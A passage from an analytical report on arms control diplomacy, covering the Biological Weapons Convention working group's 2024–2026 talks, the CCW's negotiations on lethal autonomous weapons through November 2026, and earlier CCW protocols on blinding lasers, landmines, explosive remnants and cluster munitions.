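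The cooperation body would have an advisory group of all members, a small steering group and a fund that relies on voluntary contributions. Guthrie thinks a good test of the body would be whether it attracts new money, and he was struck by how rarely delegates discussed this. If donors paid for their existing projects through the new fund, developing countries would gain little.

A third body, a new working group open to all members, would discuss compliance and verification. Under a 2025 proposal, it would meet for 20 days a year and cost about $600,000, or nearly 30% of the BWC's budget. Inspections would cost far more than these meetings.

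### Iran and Russia

In late 2024, many governments hoped to set up the science and cooperation bodies early, at a special conference. Iran objected to separating them from the rest of the package. "Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed," its delegation said, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project (2024). On the night of 12 December, Russia stopped the consultations by objecting that the mandate ruled out setting up the bodies separately.

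The next morning the group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, told delegates he had thought the devil was "confined to the details" but now saw it was in the room. Guthrie called the speech the most furious he had seen in international diplomacy. Thirty-nine governments, including the United States, signed a paper rejecting Russia's reading of the mandate. A special conference, which needed requests from 94 members, never took place.

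Guthrie regards Iran's objections as substantive, because Iran has consistently argued that members should treat every part of the mandate equally. This position also gives Iran a bargaining advantage, since Western governments cannot get scientific advice or talks on verification without settling the cooperation issues that developing countries care about. Russia seemed to him to use procedural objections to prevent discussion of substance. But he admits that he has no clear evidence of what either government wants from the BWC.

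The group had hoped to finish in 2025. That December, delegates went through a 29-page draft paragraph by paragraph and reached only page 21, with about half the text agreed. Russia spoke more often than any other country. Guthrie could not tell whether its delegates wanted a better report or were using up time to avoid blocking it openly. Iran repeatedly proposed amendments that no other country had supported in earlier sessions.

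At Canada's suggestion, Meyer began to reject any amendment that only one delegation supported. "Consensus here is not a veto," he told the delegations. This sped up the drafting, since a lone delegation could no longer hold up a paragraph by proposing new words. But the rule for adopting the final report stayed the same, so one country could still block it.

Delegates also disagreed about how the new bodies should make decisions. A few governments, including some that had recently blocked agreement, wanted them to work strictly by consensus. Others objected that this would give every state a veto over routine work. Guthrie wondered how many delegates defending consensus knew what their own governments had said about it in 2001, when the United States used it to stop the protocol talks.

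He concluded in February 2026 that only a few delegations were holding up the package, because the vast majority of delegates he had spoken to supported it. This is useful evidence, but governments that dislike the package may find it convenient to let Iran and Russia object. The objectors also change with the subject. The United States supported the Tianjin guidelines in 2022, but in December 2025 it refused to endorse them unless the text mentioned other guidelines too. In August 2026 it was the only country to speak against accepting money for the cooperation fund from non-members such as the European Union.

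### What the United States and China say about verification

In September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" for biological weapons. A senior American official attended an event in Geneva about the idea that December, but many details remained unsettled. Guthrie asks whether governments would let a shared system learn from classified information, and whether they would trust its conclusions if nobody could explain how it reached them. An AI system also could not by itself give inspectors the right to enter a laboratory.

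The United States has tried to narrow the working group's discussion. In February 2026 it proposed that verification talks cover only Article I, the main ban, and Article II, which requires members to destroy or convert any weapons they have, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Many delegations resisted. Some also wanted to verify whether exporters were meeting their duty under Article X to share technology, while others pointed out that other articles also contain prohibitions. In August the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding", which members had already accepted in the 2022 mandate.

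China published a policy paper in November 2025 calling for a legally binding protocol with an "effective verification mechanism". Taken at face value, this proposal is much closer to the 2001 draft than the American position. However, during the earlier talks China had supported a protocol in principle but objected to many of the draft's provisions. We cannot tell from the paper which inspections China would now accept in its own laboratories.

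Russia also blames the United States for the lack of a binding protocol. The United States, China and Russia all say they support some form of verification, so a general commitment to it reveals little about what each would accept. Negotiating a detailed text would force them to be specific, but those negotiations have not yet begun.

Delegates also disagree about whether every verification measure must be binding. Some argue that no voluntary system could be effective, while others would add voluntary measures to a binding core. If members adopted the voluntary measures first, a reluctant government could cite them as a reason to delay the binding ones.

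### The last two sessions

When the August 2026 session began, Meyer asked delegates to confirm paragraphs they had already accepted in informal talks, and some refused, starting with the first paragraph. After he moved the work into small groups, they settled the section on voluntary reports and almost all of the text on what a verification group would discuss. They did not settle the role of consensus, the powers of the annual meetings, or some of the wording on export restrictions.

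By the end of the session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on more than nine-tenths of the text. The report may be further from completion than that suggests, because Meyer had set aside the most divisive subjects. In the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), Guthrie reported that Bencini, on his last working day in Geneva, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Bencini said members would not repeat the past four years of work and would return to where they were before the 2022 conference.

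The final session opened on 7 December 2026 and runs until 11 December, so its outcome is not yet known. In a video message, António Guterres told delegates that the BWC still had no permanent body to assess new science and no dedicated mechanism for cooperation, according to The Brussels Times. These are two of the bodies the working group has been trying to create.

### What is left for 2027

Members are due to choose dates for the Tenth Review Conference at their annual meeting, which begins on 14 December. Even if the working group adopts its report, the conference must approve the recommendations, and governments will probably reopen parts of the text. Members will also have to pay for the package. Guthrie cites estimates that the first phase would cost two to three times the current budget, or roughly $4 million to $6 million a year.

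Most of these proposals would be much weaker than the 2001 draft protocol.

| | Draft protocol, 2001 | Working group's proposals, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on laboratories | Compulsory, with penalties for delay | Voluntary |
| Visits | Up to 120 a year | None |
| Investigations | The organisation could order them by vote | None; a new group would discuss verification |
| Peaceful cooperation | A committee that could make recommendations | An advisory group, a steering group and a voluntary fund |
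| Staff | About 250 | More than the present four, but members have not agreed on a number |

The package would still be useful, because members could get regular scientific advice instead of relying on a brief review every five years, and the verification group might work out which inspections are practical. But a government could support the whole package without having to admit inspectors.

Guthrie expects the new bodies to report to the Eleventh Review Conference, around 2032, and hopes that members will then begin substantive negotiations. Meyer has suggested drafting some decisions so that they can take effect in 2027, which could bring those measures forward by five years. But delegates who wanted a permanent BWC organisation heard in December 2025 that setting one up would take at least a decade, even if negotiations on a legal agreement began immediately.

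If the working group fails, the review conference could still create some of the new bodies itself, but it would face the same objections with less time to resolve them. Guthrie doubts that many governments would pay for another four years of talks. Some delegates have privately wondered whether a different forum would work better, and Guthrie thinks the Geneva Protocol of 1925 would be an obvious choice. The Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so governments could improve scientific advice and investigations of alleged attacks without having to agree on technology sharing. But because the Protocol covers only the use of biological weapons, work under it would not help members find out whether a government was secretly making them.

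## Why have thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons produced no binding rules?

CCW members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 without adopting binding rules, because they have worked by consensus at every stage and Russia, the United States and a few other military powers do not want such rules. By November 2026, nearly a hundred governments favoured negotiating a binding agreement or were open to it, but they could not get even a mandate to negotiate one.

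In the biological weapons talks, governments had a complete draft treaty before the United States rejected it. In the autonomous weapons talks, the objecting states have stepped in much earlier, disputing what the expert group may write and what its text is for. Governments have therefore spent much of the past thirteen years negotiating the wording of mandates.

### The mandates, 2013 to 2026

In 2013 CCW members told their chair to arrange informal expert talks on emerging technologies in autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Experts met three times between 2014 and 2016. At the Fifth Review Conference in 2016, members replaced these meetings with the Group of Governmental Experts and told it to explore options and agree on recommendations.

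The group's best-known early result was the eleven guiding principles its members endorsed in 2019. Under these, the law of armed conflict applies fully to autonomous weapons, people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and governments should check whether new weapons are lawful. On the central question of how much control a person must keep, the principles state only that the interaction between people and machines may take various forms and should ensure that the weapon's use complies with the law. Governments that wanted a ban and governments that wanted no new rules could both accept this wording. The principles are not binding, and most apply existing law to a new subject.

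Many governments hoped to go further at the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) lists the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel among the opponents. Members instead told the experts to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022).

In 2023, members asked the group to "further consider and formulate" a set of elements of an instrument, again by consensus and "without prejudging its nature". The Dutch ambassador in Geneva called this a "carefully crafted formula" in the Government of the Netherlands briefing *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The wording let each side take part without conceding anything, since supporters of a treaty could treat the elements as its first draft and Russia could treat them as material for voluntary guidelines.

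| Year | Operative verb | Intended product |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | "discuss" | None beyond a report of the discussion |
| 2016 | "explore" and "agree on" | Possible recommendations |
| 2021 | "consider" and "elaborate" | Possible measures |
| 2023 | "further consider and formulate" | A set of elements of an instrument |
| 2026 | "elaborate" | An instrument |

The task given to the experts has changed more in what they must produce than in the verbs used to describe it. Members settled on "elaborate" in November 2026, but they had already used that word in 2021. The experts were then to elaborate only "possible measures", and now they are to elaborate an instrument.

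The word does not rule out a treaty either. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, told a committee to elaborate a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the resulting treaty in 2024. But that mandate specified a convention, while the CCW's new mandate specifies only an instrument, which could be a protocol, a political declaration or a set of guidelines.

The experts have also had little time. The CCW's 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. The Ugandan diplomat who presided had agreed to do so on the understanding that the meeting would be short, and delegates skipped the general debate. The delegates gave the experts two one-week sessions in 2026 to finish three years of work.

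### What the draft would have banned and regulated

From 2024 the experts worked on a "rolling text", which their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on. It took what diplomats call a two-tier approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict and regulate all the others.

The 18 December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* by the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS, 2025) covers any combination of weapons and other technology "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Some armed forces have long had munitions that circle over an area until a radar switches on and then dive at it. The definition is broad and appears to cover them, because nobody chooses the particular radar.

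The first tier would require governments to give up only weapons that nobody could use lawfully. A munition that cannot distinguish a military radar from one at a civilian airport would be unlawful to use near a city, but it might be lawful to use far out at sea, where there are no civilian radars. It would then come under the second tier.

For the second tier, the experts could build on a report they had agreed in 2023, which called for limits on the types of target a weapon may attack and on the duration, area and scale of its operation. The person launching the anti-radar munition might have to restrict it to certain radar signals, a stretch of sea and one hour. These limits matter because whoever launches an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or when. The smaller the area and the shorter the time, the better the user can judge whether civilians are likely to be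 there.

The first tier would mostly have confirmed an existing ban, because a weapon that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict is already unlawful. The second tier could have created new duties, depending on how precise it was and whether it was binding. Much of the dispute was therefore about the second tier, including what kind of human control it should require and whether a weapon's behaviour had to be predictable.

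By late 2025, some governments thought the unfinished text was good enough. A working paper for that year's annual meeting called it "a sufficient basis to fulfil the mandate" (United Nations, 2025). The experts had another year to work on it, and they cut some of it. At consultations in early 2026, some participants complained that the latest draft no longer included previously agreed wording on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. One delegation wanted to prohibit all systems that were unpredictable or did not allow for human control.

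### The September report

In den Bosch opened the final session on 31 August 2026 by reminding delegates that their task was to agree on elements of an instrument, "nothing less, but also nothing more", according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. The delegates adopted their report by consensus on Friday 4 September. The next day, the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had agreed on the text and called it an important step, as reported in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

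Three weeks later, the *Washington Post* described how delegates had reached that agreement. The newspaper relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had seen, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). Over about 15 hours at the end of the session, American and Russian diplomats proposed one change after another. The final text lost three safeguards:

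- a requirement that autonomous systems work "predictably" and "reliably"
- a requirement to take ethical considerations into account when using AI in weapons
- a requirement that a person review military targets identified by AI before a strike

InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the *Post*'s article, adds that the drafting took place off camera and without outside observers. One of the *Post*'s sources called the process "death by a thousand paper cuts". Russia and the United States each sent about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and smaller teams could not keep up with the changes.

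The sources were anonymous, and at least some were evidently unhappy with the result. But the complaint in early 2026 about missing language on predictability supports part of the story. It also suggests that the predictability requirement had been in dispute for months and did not simply disappear in one night.

The rules of the talks favoured late deletions. The rolling text stated that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a paragraph that delegates had accepted in March could still be changed or deleted in September. The states that wanted a treaty needed a report to take to the review conference in November, but Russia and the United States did not. On the last day, this gave the two countries more bargaining power than any argument about the text.

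A Pentagon review may help explain the American changes. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, says that several of the deleted provisions resembled those in a 2023 Defense Department directive. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a revision of that directive within 90 days, but the government had not published a new version by late September. American diplomats may not have wanted to endorse internationally what the Pentagon was about to rewrite.

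Militaries' current use of AI to identify targets may have been another reason. According to InternetUA's summary, the American military used a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic to identify almost 1,000 targets in the first day of its war with Iran. The draft's definition of an autonomous weapon does not cover systems that suggest targets to a human commander, but a government that uses such systems might worry that a rule on human review would later be extended to all AI-assisted targeting.

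The deletions fell mainly on the second tier, where the draft might have gone beyond existing law, but part of that tier survived. The agreed text still defines lethal autonomous weapons and affirms the need for meaningful human control, according to World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*. It does not address weapons designed to attack people directly, which campaigners considered a major omission. None of the text was binding, so the September changes relaxed no legal duty, but they gave treaty supporters a weaker starting point for the November conference.

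### Proposals for a treaty mandate

The conference had to decide what to do with the experts' text. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. On 22 October a coalition of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy but not Britain, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of reporting by the *Guardian*.

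A day later Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee responsible for the mandate, circulated a compromise. The experts would negotiate for 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028, after which they would submit a "draft protocol". His plan gave negotiators five more days than the seven-country proposal but delayed the result by a year. It kept the instruction to negotiate and the word "protocol", which mattered most to treaty supporters.

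Magnus Løvold, who works for the advocacy group Lex International, predicted "fierce opposition" from the United States and Russia. Løvold (2026) explains in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that both governments had said they preferred open-ended discussions to negotiations, and voluntary guidelines to a protocol. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations, and the United States and Russia were among only five that voted against it.

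Support within the CCW seemed to be growing. In August, more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). By the middle of the November conference, the coalition had counted 98 states, which it announced in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

That headline overstates how firm the support was. Jurist describes the 98 as states "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument, and a government open to talks may still refuse the treaty they produce. The number is a campaign's own count, but it is plausible, since a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), mentions support from "some 100 states".

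### The conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November with a dispute about who could attend. Russia blocked the agenda over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia had used similar objections to stop the BWC's annual meetings. This time the conference reached its main business, but much of the drafting took place in private.

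Early in the week a clear majority supported a binding protocol by 2028, as Løvold reports, and a dozen states backed the one-year deadline. On Tuesday Pakistan told delegates that the decision would make or break the CCW's credibility. Over the next four days the majority gave up its proposal piece by piece.

| Time | Verb | Intended product | New rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate | A draft protocol by 2028 | Left to the negotiators |
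| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", with "consider and formulate" as an alternative | A "protocol", or "instrument or instruments" | Only "where necessary" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" | "Where appropriate" |
| Around midnight | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument with a "presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements | Not specified in Løvold's account |
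| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | "An instrument" | "Including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" | An instrument | No mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Several of these changes dealt with the same disagreement. By Thursday the text included a heavily qualified sentence suggesting that the new agreement would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law. Governments that thought existing law was sufficient could accept a text that repeated it. The CCW is already a framework for protocols, and Løvold writes that nobody knew how Friday's "framework protocol" would fit beneath it.

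The drafters made the larger concession around midnight, when they stopped specifying a protocol, so even the word "negotiate" no longer implied a treaty. Russia reportedly still rejected the word, along with "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates said the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. If so, nobody in the room could have persuaded him. But such a claim is also a useful bargaining tactic, because other delegations cannot check it.

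Most of the wording of the intermediate drafts and the times come from Løvold, who wants a treaty and strongly criticizes the outcome. Other reports support important parts of his account. Reuters saw a draft on Friday that asked states to "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures", which matches his description of that afternoon's text. It also reported that Russia repeatedly took the floor to object and propose minor amendments. As the 6 p.m. deadline approached, Reuters reported, Russian and American delegates gathered around the conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni.

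The final result is in little doubt. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), says that countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), the *Guardian* gave the wording as "to elaborate by consensus" and reported that the session ended just before 5 a.m. Jurist's description of the draft final document matches both accounts on the main points. The Swiss foreign ministry, which had good reason to present the result favourably, acknowledged that members had not agreed on a binding mandate.

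It is less clear how much Russia and the United States each contributed to the outcome. Løvold blames both in his headline, but in his account of the last hours he describes only Russia rejecting the 2 a.m. text and mentions no American objection. The United States may have been willing to negotiate an instrument whose legal status was still open, or it may have stayed quiet because Russia was already refusing.

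### Why the objecting governments refuse

Russia and the United States both defend the existing law of armed conflict, but their positions differ in detail.

Russia contends that existing law is enough. At the conference, according to Jurist, it also cited a 2024 working paper in which it had argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests within the consensus framework. Russia is therefore arguing for a process in which it can veto any balance it does not accept.

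The United States would leave most controls to individual governments, acting in line with the law of armed conflict, and it prefers voluntary international norms to prohibitions. In a 2018 working paper for the CCW, it argued that autonomy could reduce harm to civilians, for example by making strikes more accurate. More recently it has also objected to international AI rules in general. In 2025 it voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI, having supported a similar one the year before. It said the text risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, even though the resolution asked governments only to exchange views, as reported in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

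Like the United States, Israel has argued in past CCW sessions that existing law is adequate and that autonomy may have military and humanitarian advantages. An Israeli company developed the Harpy, one of the best-known anti-radar munitions, so a broad definition of autonomous weapons could affect weapons the country already makes. Israel voted against the October resolution, and Reuters listed it with Russia and the United States as an opponent of binding rules.

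India has argued that negotiating a binding instrument would be premature and that discussion should stay in the CCW. It appeared on Kahn's list of opponents in 2021 but did not vote against the resolution in October 2026. India may have changed its view, or it may only prefer to let others object.

China is harder to classify. In a 2018 position paper for the CCW, it said the weapons that concerned it had five characteristics: they are lethal, operate without human control for an entire mission, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The anti-radar munition meets only some of these conditions, and few armed forces would want a weapon that met them all. China has said it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but a ban based on this definition would affect almost no weapons that armies are likely to buy. Its support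 for negotiations would therefore be weak evidence of what treaty it would accept.

The claim that existing law suffices is partly right. Commanders must already distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and take precautions. An army that launched an uncontrollable weapon into a town would break the law even without a new protocol. A new treaty might also be out of date by the time it entered into force. Inspectors would find it hard to verify compliance, because a software change could remove a drone's need for human approval.

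Most governments at the conference replied that the drafters of these laws did not have automated targeting in mind. The rules assume that a person judges each attack, but do not define how specific that judgement must be when a machine picks the target minutes or hours later. Human Rights Watch has also warned of gaps in accountability. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians, the commander may not have foreseen the attack and the programmer may have had no part in the operation.

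The September deletions show the disagreement more clearly than the general statements do. If existing law already required a person to review targets identified by AI, writing this down would have changed very little for law-abiding states. Russia and the United States removed the requirement, which indicated that they either do not think the law requires such a review or want to keep the question open. In both cases, the law leaves room for dispute on the point that worries the other governments. This is a good reason to clarify the law, but it does not prove that a binding treaty without the main military powers would be worth having.

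### A step forward, or two more years of talk?

The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a "significant step forward" and said it proved that progress was still possible despite geopolitical tensions. According to Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026), the ministry explained that the consensus rule had ruled out the binding mandate most states wanted, and acknowledged that the main work was still to come. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, spoke of a "significant achievement" but also of a glass half full or half empty. Secretary-General António Guterres had set a 2026 deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement.

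In August, Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), called for a binding instrument (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). After the conference, the ICRC said it "regrets" that members had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots described the resulting mandate as watered down, and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said governments were postponing the problem for two more years. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports a similar assessment by the Swiss broadcaster swissinfo.

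None of these judges is neutral. Switzerland presided over the conference and worked with Peru on the compromise, while the Red Cross and the campaigners have long called for a treaty. They disagree mostly about what to compare the mandate with. It is a modest advance on the 2023 mandate, because the experts must now produce an instrument instead of a list of elements. But it is a clear retreat from Schialer's October proposal, since it drops the protocol, the negotiations and any mention of prohibitions.

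Opinions differed on whether a limited mandate was better than none. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who was also chairing the BWC working group, told Reuters on the last day of the conference that leaving with empty hands would be "terrible for the world". Stop Killer Robots had said before the conference that a mandate aimed at anything less than a protocol would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject".

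Meyer's argument is stronger if Russia or the United States might change its position by 2028, or if the experts can settle technical questions that any later treaty would need to answer. If neither government will change its position, the campaigners have the stronger argument, because the mandate then mainly gives hesitant supporters a reason not to start negotiations elsewhere, and armed forces will buy more autonomous weapons in the meantime. Activists say that drones able to strike targets on their own have already appeared in some conflicts, though not yet in large numbers, according to the Associated Press. Rules would be easier to agree before such weapons spread, because fewer governments would have to give anything up.

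The consensus rule affected this outcome. Two-thirds of the CCW's 128 parties is 86. If that majority had been enough, and the 98 states on the campaigners' list had voted for negotiations, the mandate would have passed even if twelve of the 98 were not CCW parties. Without the rule, governments would now be preparing to negotiate a protocol, but they would still have no way to make Russia, the United States or Israel join it.

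The majority conceded so much partly because of the consensus rule, but also because it wanted to keep the main military powers in the talks. Many of its members had chosen the CCW for that reason. They too had a veto, and could have refused the final text and gone home without a mandate. BWC members made a similar judgement in 2001 when they decided not to finish their protocol without the United States.

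When the experts complete their draft in 2028, they are due to recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Russia and the United States can take part in the drafting until then without committing to anything, and either can refuse a protocol at the end. The other governments may then have to choose between voluntary guidelines that include both powers and a treaty outside the CCW without them.

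## When have treaties been strengthened under a consensus rule?

The CCW's members have added binding rules by consensus several times. In 1995 they banned blinding laser weapons, in 1996 they tightened the rules on landmines, and in 2003 they agreed on duties to clear unexploded munitions. At least one military power had serious reservations each time, so the consensus rule cannot by itself explain the deadlock over autonomous weapons. But the reluctant governments usually agreed only after negotiators changed the text to suit them.

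### Blinding lasers, 1995

In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland proposed that governments declare the use of lasers against people illegal. Most governments thought such weapons were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996). Doswald-Beck worked for the ICRC, which campaigned for a ban and took part in the talks.

By January 1995, 25 countries supported a new protocol and only the United States opposed having one. Human Rights Watch reported that American military lawyers considered it legal to blind enemy soldiers deliberately. China had not taken a position. France and Britain supported a ban but feared that soldiers using lasers for other purposes, such as measuring distances, might be accused of war crimes if they accidentally blinded someone.

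The United States changed its policy within eight months. Three members of Congress had written to the administration supporting a ban. In May, Human Rights Watch published a report on American laser programmes, which helped prompt a high-level review at the Pentagon, and in July 51 members of Congress signed another letter. On 1 September, three weeks before the CCW's review conference, the Pentagon announced that it would prohibit the use of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and that it supported negotiations.

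Meanwhile, a Chinese company had begun marketing a portable laser that could injure soldiers' eyes, and the US Army was close to buying a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thinks this news helped the campaign, because governments that had been indifferent saw that such weapons would soon exist and spread quickly. At the conference, China said it was ready to negotiate.

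The result, Protocol IV, closely follows the new American policy. It bans the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. It does not cover blindness that is a side effect of other military lasers, including those aimed at optical equipment. This exception could be a large loophole, since a laser aimed at a pair of binoculars blinds whoever is looking through them. Doswald-Beck argues that the exception would not excuse such an injury, because it would be deliberate.

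Ten states also wanted to ban production. Four objected that this would require verification, which delegates had no time to negotiate, and the conference left production out.

The United States therefore gave up one type of weapon and kept the lasers its forces relied on. It cancelled the rifle-mounted laser in October, while the conference was still meeting. Goldblat, in *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons*, judged that blinding lasers had limited military value. Their limited value probably made it easier for the campaign to succeed.

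### Landmines, 1996

The same review conference's main task, revising the CCW's 1980 protocol on mines, was harder. Talks broke down in Vienna in October 1995, and delegates needed two more sessions before they adopted Amended Protocol II by consensus on 3 May 1996.

It extended the rules to civil wars, banned anti-personnel mines that standard equipment cannot detect, and restricted mine transfers. Armies may use anti-personnel mines outside fenced and guarded areas only if the mines destroy or deactivate themselves. Governments must punish people who violate the rules.

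Armies had already laid more than 100 million mines around the world, and many governments still considered them indispensable, as the conference president acknowledged in the United Nations' *Summary Record of the (First Part) of the 14th Meeting* (1996). China called mines an effective means of self-defence. India wanted to keep them to defend its borders, although it had proposed banning them completely in civil wars. Belarus, which had inherited much of its arsenal from the Soviet Union, said that carrying out arms agreements was a heavy burden, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 14th Meeting (Second Part)* (1996).

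The conference won these governments over mainly by giving them time, and they do not seem to have changed their minds about the value of mines. A government could put off meeting the standards on detection and self-destruction for up to nine years after the protocol entered into force in December 1998. Some governments therefore had until December 2007, more than eleven years after the conference. Members also left out independent verification, which the United States and the European Union had wanted.

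Mexico and 34 other states had proposed a complete ban, and any CCW member among them could have blocked the weaker text. Mexico accepted it, hoping that later conferences would go further. Switzerland reasoned that inadequate restrictions on everyone were better than none. The ICRC regretted that a humanitarian treaty had for the first time allowed continued use of an indiscriminate weapon. Canada had already offered to host a meeting of governments that wanted a ban, which led to a separate treaty the following year.

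### Unexploded munitions, 2003

Many shells, bombs and grenades fail to explode when used, and armies abandon others. In a study of postwar Kosovo, the ICRC found that such munitions caused more than two-thirds of the civilian casualties from unexploded weapons, and anti-personnel mines caused the rest. Maresca, in *A new protocol on explosive remnants of war*, describes how the ICRC and a British campaign group brought the problem to the CCW in 2000. Members adopted Protocol V, which covers these munitions, in 2003.

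Under the protocol, each side must clear the territory it controls after the fighting. It must also help, "where feasible", to clear munitions it has left elsewhere, and must record and share information about what it used.

The United States preferred a political declaration, which it said governments could finish sooner, but nearly all the others wanted binding rules. It accepted a protocol at the last session, after delegates had amended several key provisions. Not all of these amendments weakened the text. An earlier draft required the two sides only "to cooperate" in clearing munitions outside their own territory, and the United States proposed the stronger duty to provide help.

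Other objections required different compromises. France did not want binding rules and voluntary advice in the same document. Delegates added a preamble that made clear which parts were voluntary. Italy, France and Japan opposed applying the rules to past wars, so delegates limited the main duties to future conflicts but gave affected countries a right to seek help with munitions already in the ground.

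Members left the most expensive proposal out of Protocol V. Switzerland had proposed that submunitions (the small bomblets that cluster weapons scatter over a wide area) should destroy or deactivate themselves if they failed to explode. China, Russia and Pakistan raised concerns about the cost, and the experts moved the subject into a separate discussion. The protocol therefore did not require any government to give up or modify a weapon.

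### Cluster munitions, 2011

Norway launched the Oslo process, a set of talks on a cluster munitions treaty outside the CCW. In 2007, the United States responded by dropping its opposition to negotiating on these weapons within the CCW, according to Article 36's *Cluster munitions and the CCW*. Governments in the Oslo process finished a broad ban in 2008, but the largest producers did not join, and the CCW talks continued.

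The CCW draft would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and restricted newer ones. For another 12 years, governments could have kept using newer weapons that failed the safety standards. Most major producers, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, at least tacitly supported the draft, according to Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails*. The American delegation said the draft would rule out more than two million American weapons. Russia put the cost to producers at "billions, not millions" of dollars.

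This time, the states that wanted stricter rules blocked the protocol. On the last afternoon of the November 2011 review conference, the United States proposed amendments that removed most references to the use of cluster munitions, hoping to answer complaints that the protocol would authorise it. After a 50-minute break to discuss the amendments, Costa Rica spoke for 50 states and declared that there was no consensus, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 6th meeting* (2011). Costa Rica complained that the amended text would allow continued production and would not regulate use at all.

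Many of these states had joined the 2008 ban. According to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Bombs* (2011), they feared that governments would set a precedent by following a strong treaty with a weaker one on the same subject for the first time. An Austrian official said producers wanted a "seal of approval for continued use". Opponents also said negotiators had ignored their objections for years.

France had joined the ban too, but it supported the protocol. It estimated that the protocol would affect four to five times as many weapons as the ban alone. Israel pointed out that states outside the ban faced no specific restrictions on cluster munitions, so even a weak protocol would have added some. This is a strong argument about those states' obligations, but the opponents were more concerned with how a weaker treaty would affect the stigma the ban had created, which is much harder to measure.

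The draft protocol would have added binding obligations to the CCW, so its failure left the treaty unstrengthened. But the consensus rule may not have decided the outcome. The CCW had 114 parties, and if all of them had voted under a two-thirds rule, 39 opponents could have defeated the protocol. Israel said that some of the 50 opposing states did not belong to the CCW, but even if eleven did not, the remaining 39 would have been enough. The protocol might have passed under a simple majority rule.

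### Chemical schedules, 2019

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. Its lists of particular chemicals, called schedules, determine what governments must declare and let inspectors check. Members had not changed these lists since the treaty entered into force in 1997, although Western governments had known for years about a group of Soviet nerve agents called Novichoks.

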